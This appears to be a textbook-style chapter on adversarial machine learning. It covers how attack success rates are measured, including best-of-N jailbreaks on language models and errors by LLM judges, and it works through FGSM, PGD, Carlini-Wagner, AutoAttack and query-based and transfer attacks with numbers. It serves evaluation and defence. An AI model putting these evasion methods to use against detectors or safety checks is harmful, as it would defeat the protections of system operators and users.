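Suppose a network handles a million events, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has an FPR of 1%. If TPR falls from 95% to 19%, as in the example with files, the number of missed attacks rises from five to 81. False alarms stay at 9,999, so the total number of alarms falls only from 10,094 to 10,018, and an operator who monitors alarm volume would hardly notice the attack. If a miss costs $1,000 and a false alarm $5, the total cost rises from about $55,000 to $131,000, a factor of 2.4, while the number of misses rises by a factor of 16.

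Even before the attack, fewer than 1% of the alarms in this example were correct. Cárdenas and Baras call the failure to anticipate this the base-rate fallacy. They suggest plotting TPR against the share of alarms that are false, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate.

The expected cost is only as reliable as its inputs. Operators choose the cost of a miss somewhat subjectively, and attackers can change p by attacking more or less often. Cárdenas and Baras consider a case where the attacker controls p, both kinds of error cost the same, and the detector has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 50%. An operator who follows every alarm is wrong in nearly 50% of cases when attacks are rare, while one who never investigates is wrong whenever an attack occurs. An operator who randomly follows the alarms with a probability of 4/5, and otherwise doesn't investigate, is wrong in 40% of cases however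 often the attacker attacks. This guarantee assumes that the attacker can't also change the TPR, but adversarial inputs do change it.

### Sampling error

Researchers usually test an attack on a sample of inputs, so the measured rate has a margin of error. For a rate p measured on n independent inputs, the 95% margin is roughly ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is near 50%, the margin is about 14 percentage points with 50 inputs and 7 with 200. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found margins of 12 to 14 points and 5.5 to 6.9 points at these sample sizes by repeatedly resampling its own results.

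Many published differences are smaller than that. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested attacks on models that interpret images, with 100 items per model. Against Gemini-3.5-Flash, its best attack succeeded on 85% of items (95% interval 76.7% to 90.7%) and the closest rival on 84%. The paper advises caution about this one-point lead. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the new attacks led by 44 to 61 points, far more than sampling error could explain.

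A measured attack success rate of zero also has a margin of error. If an attack succeeds 3% of the time, the chance of seeing no success in 100 independent tries is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 100 unsuccessful tries are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. Random testing is particularly poor at finding rare system failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. A deliberate search may find it much sooner.

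These formulas assume that the test items are independent. The 500 prompts in the family of jailbreaks that MTK missed on Llama-3 all made essentially the same request with different endings. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a new set with 850 different requests. The TPR hardly changed, going from 11.4% to 11.2% on Llama-2 and from 0.2% to 0.7% on Llama-3, so the weakness was not limited to one request.

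The detector can also introduce chance variation. On another model, Mistral, the researchers kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the stored examples that MTK compares them with. MTK's TPR for the same family ranged from 0 to 100%. A margin of error calculated from the number of prompts would not include this variation.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

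1 − (1 − p)^N

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Repetition helps only if something varies between attempts. Some detectors always give an identical file the same score, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different responses.

The formula also assumes that all items are equally vulnerable. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success on half the items and no chance on the other half, the average is still 1%. But after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded on 43% of items, and no number of attempts will take that above 50%. For a given average, differences between items can only reduce the success rate over many attempts.

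Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, which they estimate from the number of successes on each item. For large N, the share of items on which the attacker succeeds at least once is then approximately

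1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of items that still resist shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so a small α means that further attempts add little. If α is 0.4 and 40% of items have resisted 100 attempts, about 16% should resist 1,000. Using 100 attempts per item, the researchers predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The estimates apply only to the combination of attack, model, judge and items that produced them.

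Which of two attacks is more effective can depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than one that used a specially trained language model, but overtook it within 15 attempts. The success rate for a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to how effective an attack will be when an attacker can automate thousands of attempts.

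### Comparing success rates from different studies

Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and do so accurately. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) develop these conditions for jailbreaks in *Comparison requires valid measurement* and find that well-known studies violate them.

One earlier study reported a success rate of 89% for a method that varies the settings with which a model generates text, and 31% for GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request. Most of the apparent advantage came from trying many times. The first method generated 392 responses to each request and selected the most promising one, while GCG generated only one. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, the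 success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings.

They then sent 160 unaltered requests from another study to Llama 2, 50 times each, with the randomness of its responses set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88%, though with a different judge. A new attack that makes many attempts should therefore have to outperform simply repeating the unaltered request.

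The requests used in a study may not test what the researchers intend. Some of those 160 supposedly harmful requests asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. In the category of political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of ten requests would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Answers to the other nine still raise the success rate, though the model may have done nothing wrong by giving them.

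Deciding whether an attack succeeded is also harder for text than for images. An image classifier's answer either matches the correct label or doesn't, but someone must judge whether a free-form response is harmful, and researchers commonly give this task to another model. If α now stands for the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR of the judge × α + FPR of the judge × (1 − α)

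Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system's responses, and 90% and 30% on the second's, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to justify comparing the systems' measured rates. Researchers who know the judge's TPR and FPR for each system can solve the equation for α and recover the true 50%.

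Such errors can be large. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 responses that HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, had labelled as successful attacks, and found that only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out that a defence can contain the same model that serves as the judge. That defence would block everything the judge labels harmful and get a perfect score, even if the judge misses other harmful responses. They also note that companies often update their models without announcement, so two studies that name the same model may have tested different systems.

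Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that studies define success precisely, count attempts the same way for every method, and report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack. Readers can rarely make these corrections afterwards, because doing so requires a detailed record of individual responses.

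## How do attackers find damaging inputs when they can see inside the model?

An attacker who has a copy of the model can use backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, to calculate how each part of an input affects the score. The attacker then keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradients to adjust the input, instead of adjusting the weights as in training.

An attacker who can see inside the model needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, J(x, y) = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y. The loss is near zero when p_y is near 1, and it grows as p_y falls. The attacker can look either for the change to the input that produces the largest loss within a fixed size limit or for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

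### The fast gradient sign method

The single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used to test their linear explanation is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every part of the input moves up or down by the full ε. The attack needs just one gradient computation.

A logistic model with two inputs is small enough to attack by hand. In this example, the weights are w = (2, −1), the constant is b = 0, and the model assigns label 1 whenever the logit is above zero. The input is x = (0.6, 0.4), its correct label is 1, and ε is 0.3.

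1. The logit is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.8. The model gives label 1 a probability of 69%, and the loss is 0.37.
2. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.69) × w, or (−0.62, +0.31).
3. The signs are (−1, +1), so the first input falls by 0.3 and the second rises by 0.3. The new input is (0.3, 0.7).
4. The new logit is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.7 = −0.1. The probability of label 1 is now 47.5%, the loss is 0.74, and the label flips.

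No other change within the budget does more damage. The logit of a linear model can move by at most ε Σ |wᵢ|, here 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9, and this step moves it by the full amount. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same method with a budget of 0.25 to a logistic model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

### Why one step is not enough for a deep network

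The calculation above relies on the gradient pointing the same way everywhere. Suppose the model also has a hidden unit that adds 4 × (x₂ − 0.65) to the logit whenever the second input, x₂, exceeds 0.65. The unit is inactive at the starting point, so FGSM still moves to (0.3, 0.7). The unit adds 0.2 there, which brings the logit to +0.1, so the attack fails. Yet (0.3, 0.65) is also within the budget and has a logit of −0.05. An attacker who recomputes the gradient at (0.3, 0.7) finds that raising x₂ now raises the logit, and needs to lower x₂ by only 0.05 to succeed.

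Deep networks contain many such units, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found changes of slope along the FGSM direction between images and their adversarial versions.

Pan (2026) recorded an extreme case in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* by training a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM inputs with a budget of 8/255, generating new inputs throughout training. Within a single pass through the training data, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network still resisted FGSM. More frequent measurements showed that the cosine between the two attacks' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.82 to 0.00 within 100 training batches. A three-step attack also gave a misleading result, with accuracy under it rising to 86%.

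### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the gradient step and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))]

α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the input back within the budget. Under an L∞ budget, the projection moves any value more than ε from the original to the nearest limit, and it also keeps pixels within the valid brightness range. In the original two-input model with α = 0.1, three steps move the input to (0.5, 0.5), (0.4, 0.6) and then (0.3, 0.7), with logits of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. A fourth step would move it to (0.2, 0.8), but the projection returns it to (0.3, 0.7). PGD therefore ends at the same input as FGSM when the model is linear.

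The projection can also enforce other limits. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) attacked models that predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. The attack could change six numeric fields, such as age and weekly working hours, but no categorical ones.

The steps must also be large enough, or numerous enough, to use the full budget. Rivas and Frank note that the attack they used during training took ten steps of 0.01 from the original input, so it could change a value by at most 0.10, although its nominal budget was 0.3. For their final tests, they set the step size to a fifth of the budget, so that ten steps could cross the permitted range from one limit to the other.

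PGD usually begins at a random point within the budget. Following the gradient can end at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though a higher loss exists elsewhere. Attackers therefore often restart from several points and keep any input that succeeds. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima they found were about as far apart as random points, but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find maxima with much higher losses.

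Restarts still made some difference in their tests. They trained a network on PGD inputs made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point. With 20 starting points it fell to 90.4%, and with 100 steps from each, to 89.3%.

*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) compared FGSM and PGD at equal budgets on a small MNIST network with no special training. The network classified 98.63% of unaltered test digits correctly. PGD took 20 steps of 0.01 from a random start.

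| L∞ budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Extra loss from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 points |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 points |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 points |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 points |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 points |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 points |

The attacks are almost equally effective at a budget of 0.02, as expected if the network is nearly linear over such short distances. The gap is widest at 0.15, where PGD causes 28 points more damage, and it closes again at 0.30 because FGSM leaves so little accuracy to remove. Five different random starts at 0.15 gave accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%, so luck in the starting point doesn't explain the gap. The comparison probably understates what PGD can do, because twenty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.20, while a budget of 0.15 permits a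 range 0.30 wide. A pixel that starts near the wrong limit therefore can't reach the other one.

PGD's advantage over FGSM applies to the model that supplies the gradients. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) tested inputs built against a neural network on a random forest malware detector, and FGSM succeeded more often than PGD at every budget.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD look for the most damage within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead looked for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen label t. Their L2 attack minimises

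‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ)

The z values are the logits, and the first term is the size of the change. With κ set to zero, the second term is positive while another label has a higher logit than t, and zero otherwise. With a larger κ, the search continues until t's logit exceeds every other by κ, which produces a more confident mistake. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed.

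For the two-input model, the shortest path to the boundary runs along the weight vector w, so the change is −0.8 × w / (2² + 1²), or (−0.32, +0.16). This change leads to (0.28, 0.56), where the logit is exactly zero, and any further move in the same direction flips the label. Its L2 norm is 0.36, compared with 0.42 for the FGSM change, but it moves the first input by 0.32, which exceeds the L∞ limit of 0.3.

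A deep network has no such formula, so the attack follows gradients and has to find a good value of c. If c is too small, the search leaves the image almost unchanged and the attack fails. If c is too large, the search reaches the new label but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c in a binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps for each. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents an open-source library of attacks and defences, describes this search. After each round, the program stores the new input if it is the successful one closest to the original so far, and then adjusts c.

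The image must also remain valid. Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and let the search change v freely. This meant they didn't have to clip pixels after every step. Clipping can disrupt search methods that carry momentum from earlier steps. At the end, they rounded each pixel to one of the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. If rounding undid the attack, they restored it by changing one pixel at a time.

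They also tested seven versions of f, and the best needed changes about a third as large as the worst did. Cross-entropy did poorly because its gradient was about a millionth near the original image but about a half near the adversarial one, so a value of c large enough to start the search was far too large later on. The logit gap changes at a much steadier rate, so one value of c can work throughout.

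Using logits also defeated defensive distillation, a defence that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defence made a network's logits roughly 100 times larger, which pushed the softmax probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the loss rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Earlier attacks relied on that gradient to choose their changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image, though it needed larger changes than on undefended networks. The average L2 norm of the changes rose from 1.76 to 2.2 for MNIST digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

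This precision made the L2 and L∞ versions typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, though none took more than a few minutes per image.

### How the objective determines the harm

The same gradient methods can cause different kinds of mistake, depending on the quantity the attacker raises or lowers. Raising the loss for the correct label produces any wrong label. To get a chosen label t, the attacker lowers the loss for t instead:

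x′ = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, t))

Causing any wrong label and causing a chosen wrong label are the same goal when a classifier has two categories, but very different goals when it has a thousand. Carlini and Wagner tested both on Inception v3, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and allowed changes of any size. The one-step attack always produced some wrong label, but it produced a randomly chosen one for only 2% of images. A version that took many small steps produced the chosen label for 99%.

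Making a model output a particular wrong label takes a larger change to the input than making it output any wrong label. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the change had an average L2 norm of 0.32 for the easiest wrong label, 0.96 for a random one and 2.22 for the hardest in a sample of labels. It is therefore easier for a vandal to make a sign-reading system misread a sign than to make it see one particular sign instead.

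Some attackers only need to change the model's confidence. If the budget in the two-input example is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the logit falls to 0.2 and the probability of the correct label falls from 69% to 55%. The label is still right, but a system that sends every decision below 60% to a human reviewer would now send this one. An attacker could overload the reviewers by doing this to many inputs.

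To cause a false alarm, the attacker starts with a harmless input and raises its score. Suppose label 1 in the example means "malicious" and a harmless input at (0.2, 0.5) has a logit of −0.1. Adding 0.3 to the first value and subtracting 0.3 from the second gives (0.5, 0.2) and a logit of 0.8, so the model flags it. A missed detection uses the same arithmetic with the signs reversed. The false alarm harms whoever sent the harmless item, or the analyst who has to investigate it.

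Attacks can also cause harm that they weren't designed to cause. Rivas and Frank's attack was designed only to raise the loss on the correct answer. At a budget of 0.3, measured in standard deviations of each field, it lowered an ordinary logistic model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on high earners and on low earners) from 76.5% to 64.1%. It also widened the gap between the shares of men and women the model predicted to be high earners, from 19.0 to 23.9 percentage points.

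### AutoAttack

PGD's results depend on the step size, the number of steps and restarts, and the loss function, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore combines four attacks with fixed settings into one test, AutoAttack.

Two of the four attacks are versions of an automatic PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole permitted range, to explore the region before smaller steps refine the result. It checks its progress at set points, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41 and 57, then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving,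 it resumes from the best input found so far.

The two versions differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the correct label's lead over its closest rival. Dividing by another difference of logits makes the result independent of their scale. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first label is correct. The DLR is −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5. If the logits are 500, 300 and 100, every decision is the same and the DLR is still −0.5. But the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to the probability missing from the correct label, which drops from 13% to about 10⁻⁸⁷, and a computer working in 32-bit arithmetic stores that as zero.

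Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Automatic PGD lowered its accuracy from 81.3% to only 79.7% with cross-entropy, but to 41.2% with DLR. Across 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, changing the loss mattered much more than automating the step size. The best ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.8%. Automating the step size lowered this to 54.0%, and switching to DLR as well lowered it to 48.5%.

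AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which replaces the highest-scoring wrong label with a chosen one and slightly changes the denominator. It targets the nine highest-scoring wrong labels one at a time, even though any wrong label counts as a success. This takes longer than a single untargeted search, but it reduced accuracy further in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. In one of them, accuracy fell to 35.9% instead of 48.4%.

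The third part, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest successful change, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. It treats the boundary between the correct label and a target as flat, moves towards it, and repeats the calculation from the new point. The fourth, Square, tries random changes and observes the scores, without using gradients. It is limited to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an input as a failure of the model if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Four of the defended CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested, all with a budget of about 8/255, show why one attack would not have been enough. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

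| Network | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| B | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| C | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| D | 92.8 | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 |

Cross-entropy PGD makes network A appear very robust, and FAB fails completely on network B. No attack fails as badly on network D, but accuracy under all the attacks combined is still lower than under any single attack.

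AutoAttack became a standard test largely because its settings are fixed. Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and they may not find the settings that break it. A fixed test leaves them no settings to choose and makes results from different papers easier to compare. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks, which always give the same output for the same input. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported in 48 cases, and more than 10 points lower in 13 of them. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that researchers still commonly use AutoAttack for deterministic networks on CIFAR data.

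How useful each of the four parts is depends on the network. Pan ran the complete test on networks trained with a newer single-step method and found that FAB and Square lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 points beyond the two PGD versions. They are mainly useful on networks whose gradients are a poor guide for PGD. On the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, for example, accuracy was 88.6% under Square and 90.6% under both versions of automatic PGD, so random search found failures that the gradient-based attacks missed.

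Networks with random components need a different version of AutoAttack, because a single gradient may reflect one random draw more than the network's typical behaviour. For such networks, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step, and Habibi and colleagues used the same number in 2026. Two-category detectors, such as spam filters and many malware detectors, need a different loss because the DLR formula requires a third-highest logit, which they lack. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and an adaptive attack designed for a particular defence may do more damage.

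## How do attackers manage when they can only query the model, or not even that?

Without the model's weights, an attacker can't compute gradients by backpropagation. If the system returns scores, a score-based attack can use them to work out which changes to the input help. A decision-based attack needs only the label. An attacker who can't query the system at all can use a transfer attack, which means building adversarial inputs against a substitute model and trying them on the target.

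### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and comparing the results. For input value i, the finite-difference estimate is

∂s/∂xᵢ ≈ [s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x − h·eᵢ)] / (2h)

where h is a small number and h·eᵢ is a change of h to value i alone.

In the two-input logistic model from the previous section, the logit is 2x₁ − x₂ and the input is (0.6, 0.4). Raising and lowering the first value by h = 0.1 gives probabilities of 73.1% and 64.6%, a slope of about 0.43. Doing the same to the second value gives 66.8% and 71.1%, a slope of −0.21. To reduce the score, the attacker lowers the first value and raises the second. FGSM takes the same step, but the attacker has found it with four queries instead of the gradient.

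The number of queries needed grows with the size of the input. ZOO, an early attack of this type, needs two queries per input value at every step, as Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *GSBA^K*. That comes to 6,144 queries per step for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph.

A cheaper method changes all the values at once, in n random directions uⱼ:

gradient ≈ (1/n) Σ {[s(x + σuⱼ) − s(x − σuⱼ)] / (2σ)} uⱼ

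Each pair of queries measures the slope along one direction, and the sum gives more weight to directions with steeper slopes. The attacker chooses n, but a small n gives a noisy estimate. With 100 directions on the 224 × 224 photograph, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically only about 0.03. Later attacks reduce the noise by searching fewer dimensions (for example, only smooth, low-frequency patterns) or by starting from the previous step's estimate.

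### Random search

A score-based attack can also work without estimating the gradient. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes the basic loop. The attacker tracks the correct label's score minus the highest other score, tries a change to the input, and keeps it only if this difference falls. The attack succeeds once the difference is negative.

Square, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, works this way. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give the following procedure for an L∞ budget:

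1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, choose at random whether the whole square should be ε above or ε below the original.
3. Query the model, and undo the change if it hasn't helped.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

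On a 224 × 224 image, the squares start at about 50 × 50 pixels and shrink to 3 × 3 over 10,000 queries. The attack changes nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed amount from the start, and testing each proposed change takes one query. An attack that estimates gradients may need hundreds of queries before its first step.

The shape matters because convolutional networks apply small filters to square patches of the image. A change affects a filter's output most when it covers the whole patch. A 6 × 6 square completely covers 16 positions of a 3 × 3 filter, while a 3 × 12 rectangle with the same area covers 10, and 36 scattered pixels would probably cover none.

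Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on ResNet-50, a widely used network, with photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The budget was 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. Changing scattered pixels independently took 401 queries on average. Grouping the same number of pixels into a square reduced this to 153, and moving each colour in the same direction across the whole square reduced it to 73. All three versions succeeded on every image, so the averages are comparable. On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the starting stripes alone fooled it on at least half the images.

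Average query counts can mislead when attacks fail on different images. On ResNet-50 with an L2 limit of 5, the SimBA attack averaged 582 queries and Square averaged 616, but SimBA failed on 12.7% of images and Square on 0.7%. On the images where SimBA, Square and a third attack all succeeded, SimBA averaged 563 queries and Square averaged 287.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that powerful score-based attacks need only dozens of queries, compared with thousands for decision-based ones. The lower figure holds when the limit on changes to the image is fairly loose. Reza and colleagues tested Square on ResNet-50 with tighter limits. With an L2 limit of 4, which allows an average change of about 2.6 brightness steps per colour value, Square succeeded on 75.2% of images within 1,000 queries and 98.8% within 10,000. With a limit of 1, it succeeded on 26.5% and 58.1%. Their own attack, which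 finds the decision boundary and then uses the scores to follow it, reached 29.2% and 76.8% with the limit of 1.

Producing a chosen wrong label takes far more queries. With a limit of 4, Square succeeded on 19.3% of images within 5,000 queries and 79.6% within 40,000, while the newer attack succeeded on 36.3% and 98.6%. Restricting the area of the change also increases the number of queries needed. *STROKE* (2026), which alters roughly 1% or 2% of the image, needs a few thousand queries to reach high success rates.

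### When the system returns only a label

Cloud vision services and biometric systems often reveal only their final decision, according to Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. Far from the decision boundary, small changes to an input don't change the label, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them. Decision-based attacks therefore work at the boundary. They usually start with an input the model already gets wrong and move it closer to the original input.

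The first well-known version, Boundary Attack, proposes random steps that bring the image closer to the original and keeps those that leave the label wrong. It learns nothing from the steps it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those failures too. Each round of their attack has three stages:

1. Search the line between the misclassified image and the original by testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the boundary. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.
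2. Make many tiny random changes at that point. Add up the changes that leave the label wrong, subtract those that make it right, and average the result.
3. Step in the resulting direction, halving the step until the new image is misclassified. The next round then searches back towards the original.

The second stage estimates the gradient's direction as

(1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

where B is the number of changes, δ is their size, and φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for a right one. In the two-input model, the point (0.28, 0.56) lies on the boundary. Raising x₁ or lowering x₂ makes the label right, while lowering x₁ or raising x₂ makes it wrong, so the average over these four changes is (−0.5, +0.5). The direction that crosses the boundary most directly is (−0.89, +0.45). Four labels have given the correct signs but not the proportions, which emerge only from averaging many random directions.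 Chen and colleagues use 100 in the first round and increase the number with the square root of the round.

They measured the median L2 distance between original and adversarial images after a given number of queries. These are the results for ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50:

| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
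| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, chosen label | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump's median distance fell below 4 between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, whereas Square, which uses the model's scores, achieved a distance of 4 or less on three-quarters of images within 1,000 queries. Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, and at that rate 20,000 queries would take about 11 minutes.

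Many newer attacks look for the direction from the original image in which the boundary is closest. Measuring the distance in one direction requires a binary search, which Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) identify in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* as the part that takes the most queries. But the attacker needs only one query to check whether a slightly different direction is better. If the model is wrong at the current distance in the new direction, the boundary there is closer. An attack that compares 200 directions per step this way uses 200 queries, instead of 2,000 with ten-query searches. Xu and colleagues add momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one, and report better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks.

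Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can simplify the search by moving every value by the same amount and choosing only the signs. The RayS attack flips the signs in one half of the image, then the other, then in each quarter, and so on, keeping each flip that brings the boundary closer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, argue that the starting pattern matters most when the attacker has fewer than about 100 queries, because that leaves few queries to correct a bad one. They derive their starting pattern from the image's frequencies, which takes no queries. They also flip coherent regions rather than equal blocks, because a single sign helps little when different parts of a block need different signs. In earlier experiments that they cite, getting the most important 20% to 30% of the signs right was enough to fool models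 on more than 70% of images.

Counting all queries equally can understate an attacker's risk. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) separately counts "bad" queries, which the system flags as harmful and which might get an account suspended. A binary search that locates the boundary to one part in 1,000 takes about ten queries, and the system may flag several of them. An attacker who starts on the side that passes as harmless and moves in small steps may need 1,000 queries, but the system flags only the last.

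### Why attacks transfer

A transfer attack needs no feedback from the target, though some attackers first query the target to train a substitute that imitates it. The attack works if changes that raise the substitute's loss also raise the target's. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and a budget of 0.02 per input, the best attack moves the score by 2.0. If a substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for only 60% of inputs, an attack on the substitute pushes the target's score the right way on 6,000 inputs and the wrong way on 4,000, for a net shift of 0.4. This is a fifth of the best possible shift but 20 times the effect of random noise.

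For deep networks, the cosine between the substitute's and the target's gradients measures how closely the two models agree. Relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data can agree because they learn the same fragile features. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) give an upper bound on the probability of transfer that rises with the cosine. They also argue that smooth targets, whose gradients change slowly, are easier to attack by transfer because substitutes tend to be smooth too. Training with a lower learning rate made targets less smooth and improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while a higher learning rate improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%.

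The bound alone doesn't establish the point about smoothness, because a less smooth target raises the bound if the cosine stays the same. The argument depends on the cosine falling as well, which Zimmer and Karame checked experimentally.

### What raises transfer

An attack can fit its substitute too closely. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than 100 transfer attacks. The main tests used ResNet-50 as the substitute, 1,000 images, and an L∞ budget of 16/255. Iterative attacks that aimed at any wrong label ran for ten steps. The altered images were tried on eight ordinary networks, including ResNet-50, and on five defences. The table shows the percentage of images that each model misclassified, and the last column averages the 12 models and defences other than the substitute.

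| Attack | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained network | Average of the 12 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 | 28.7 |
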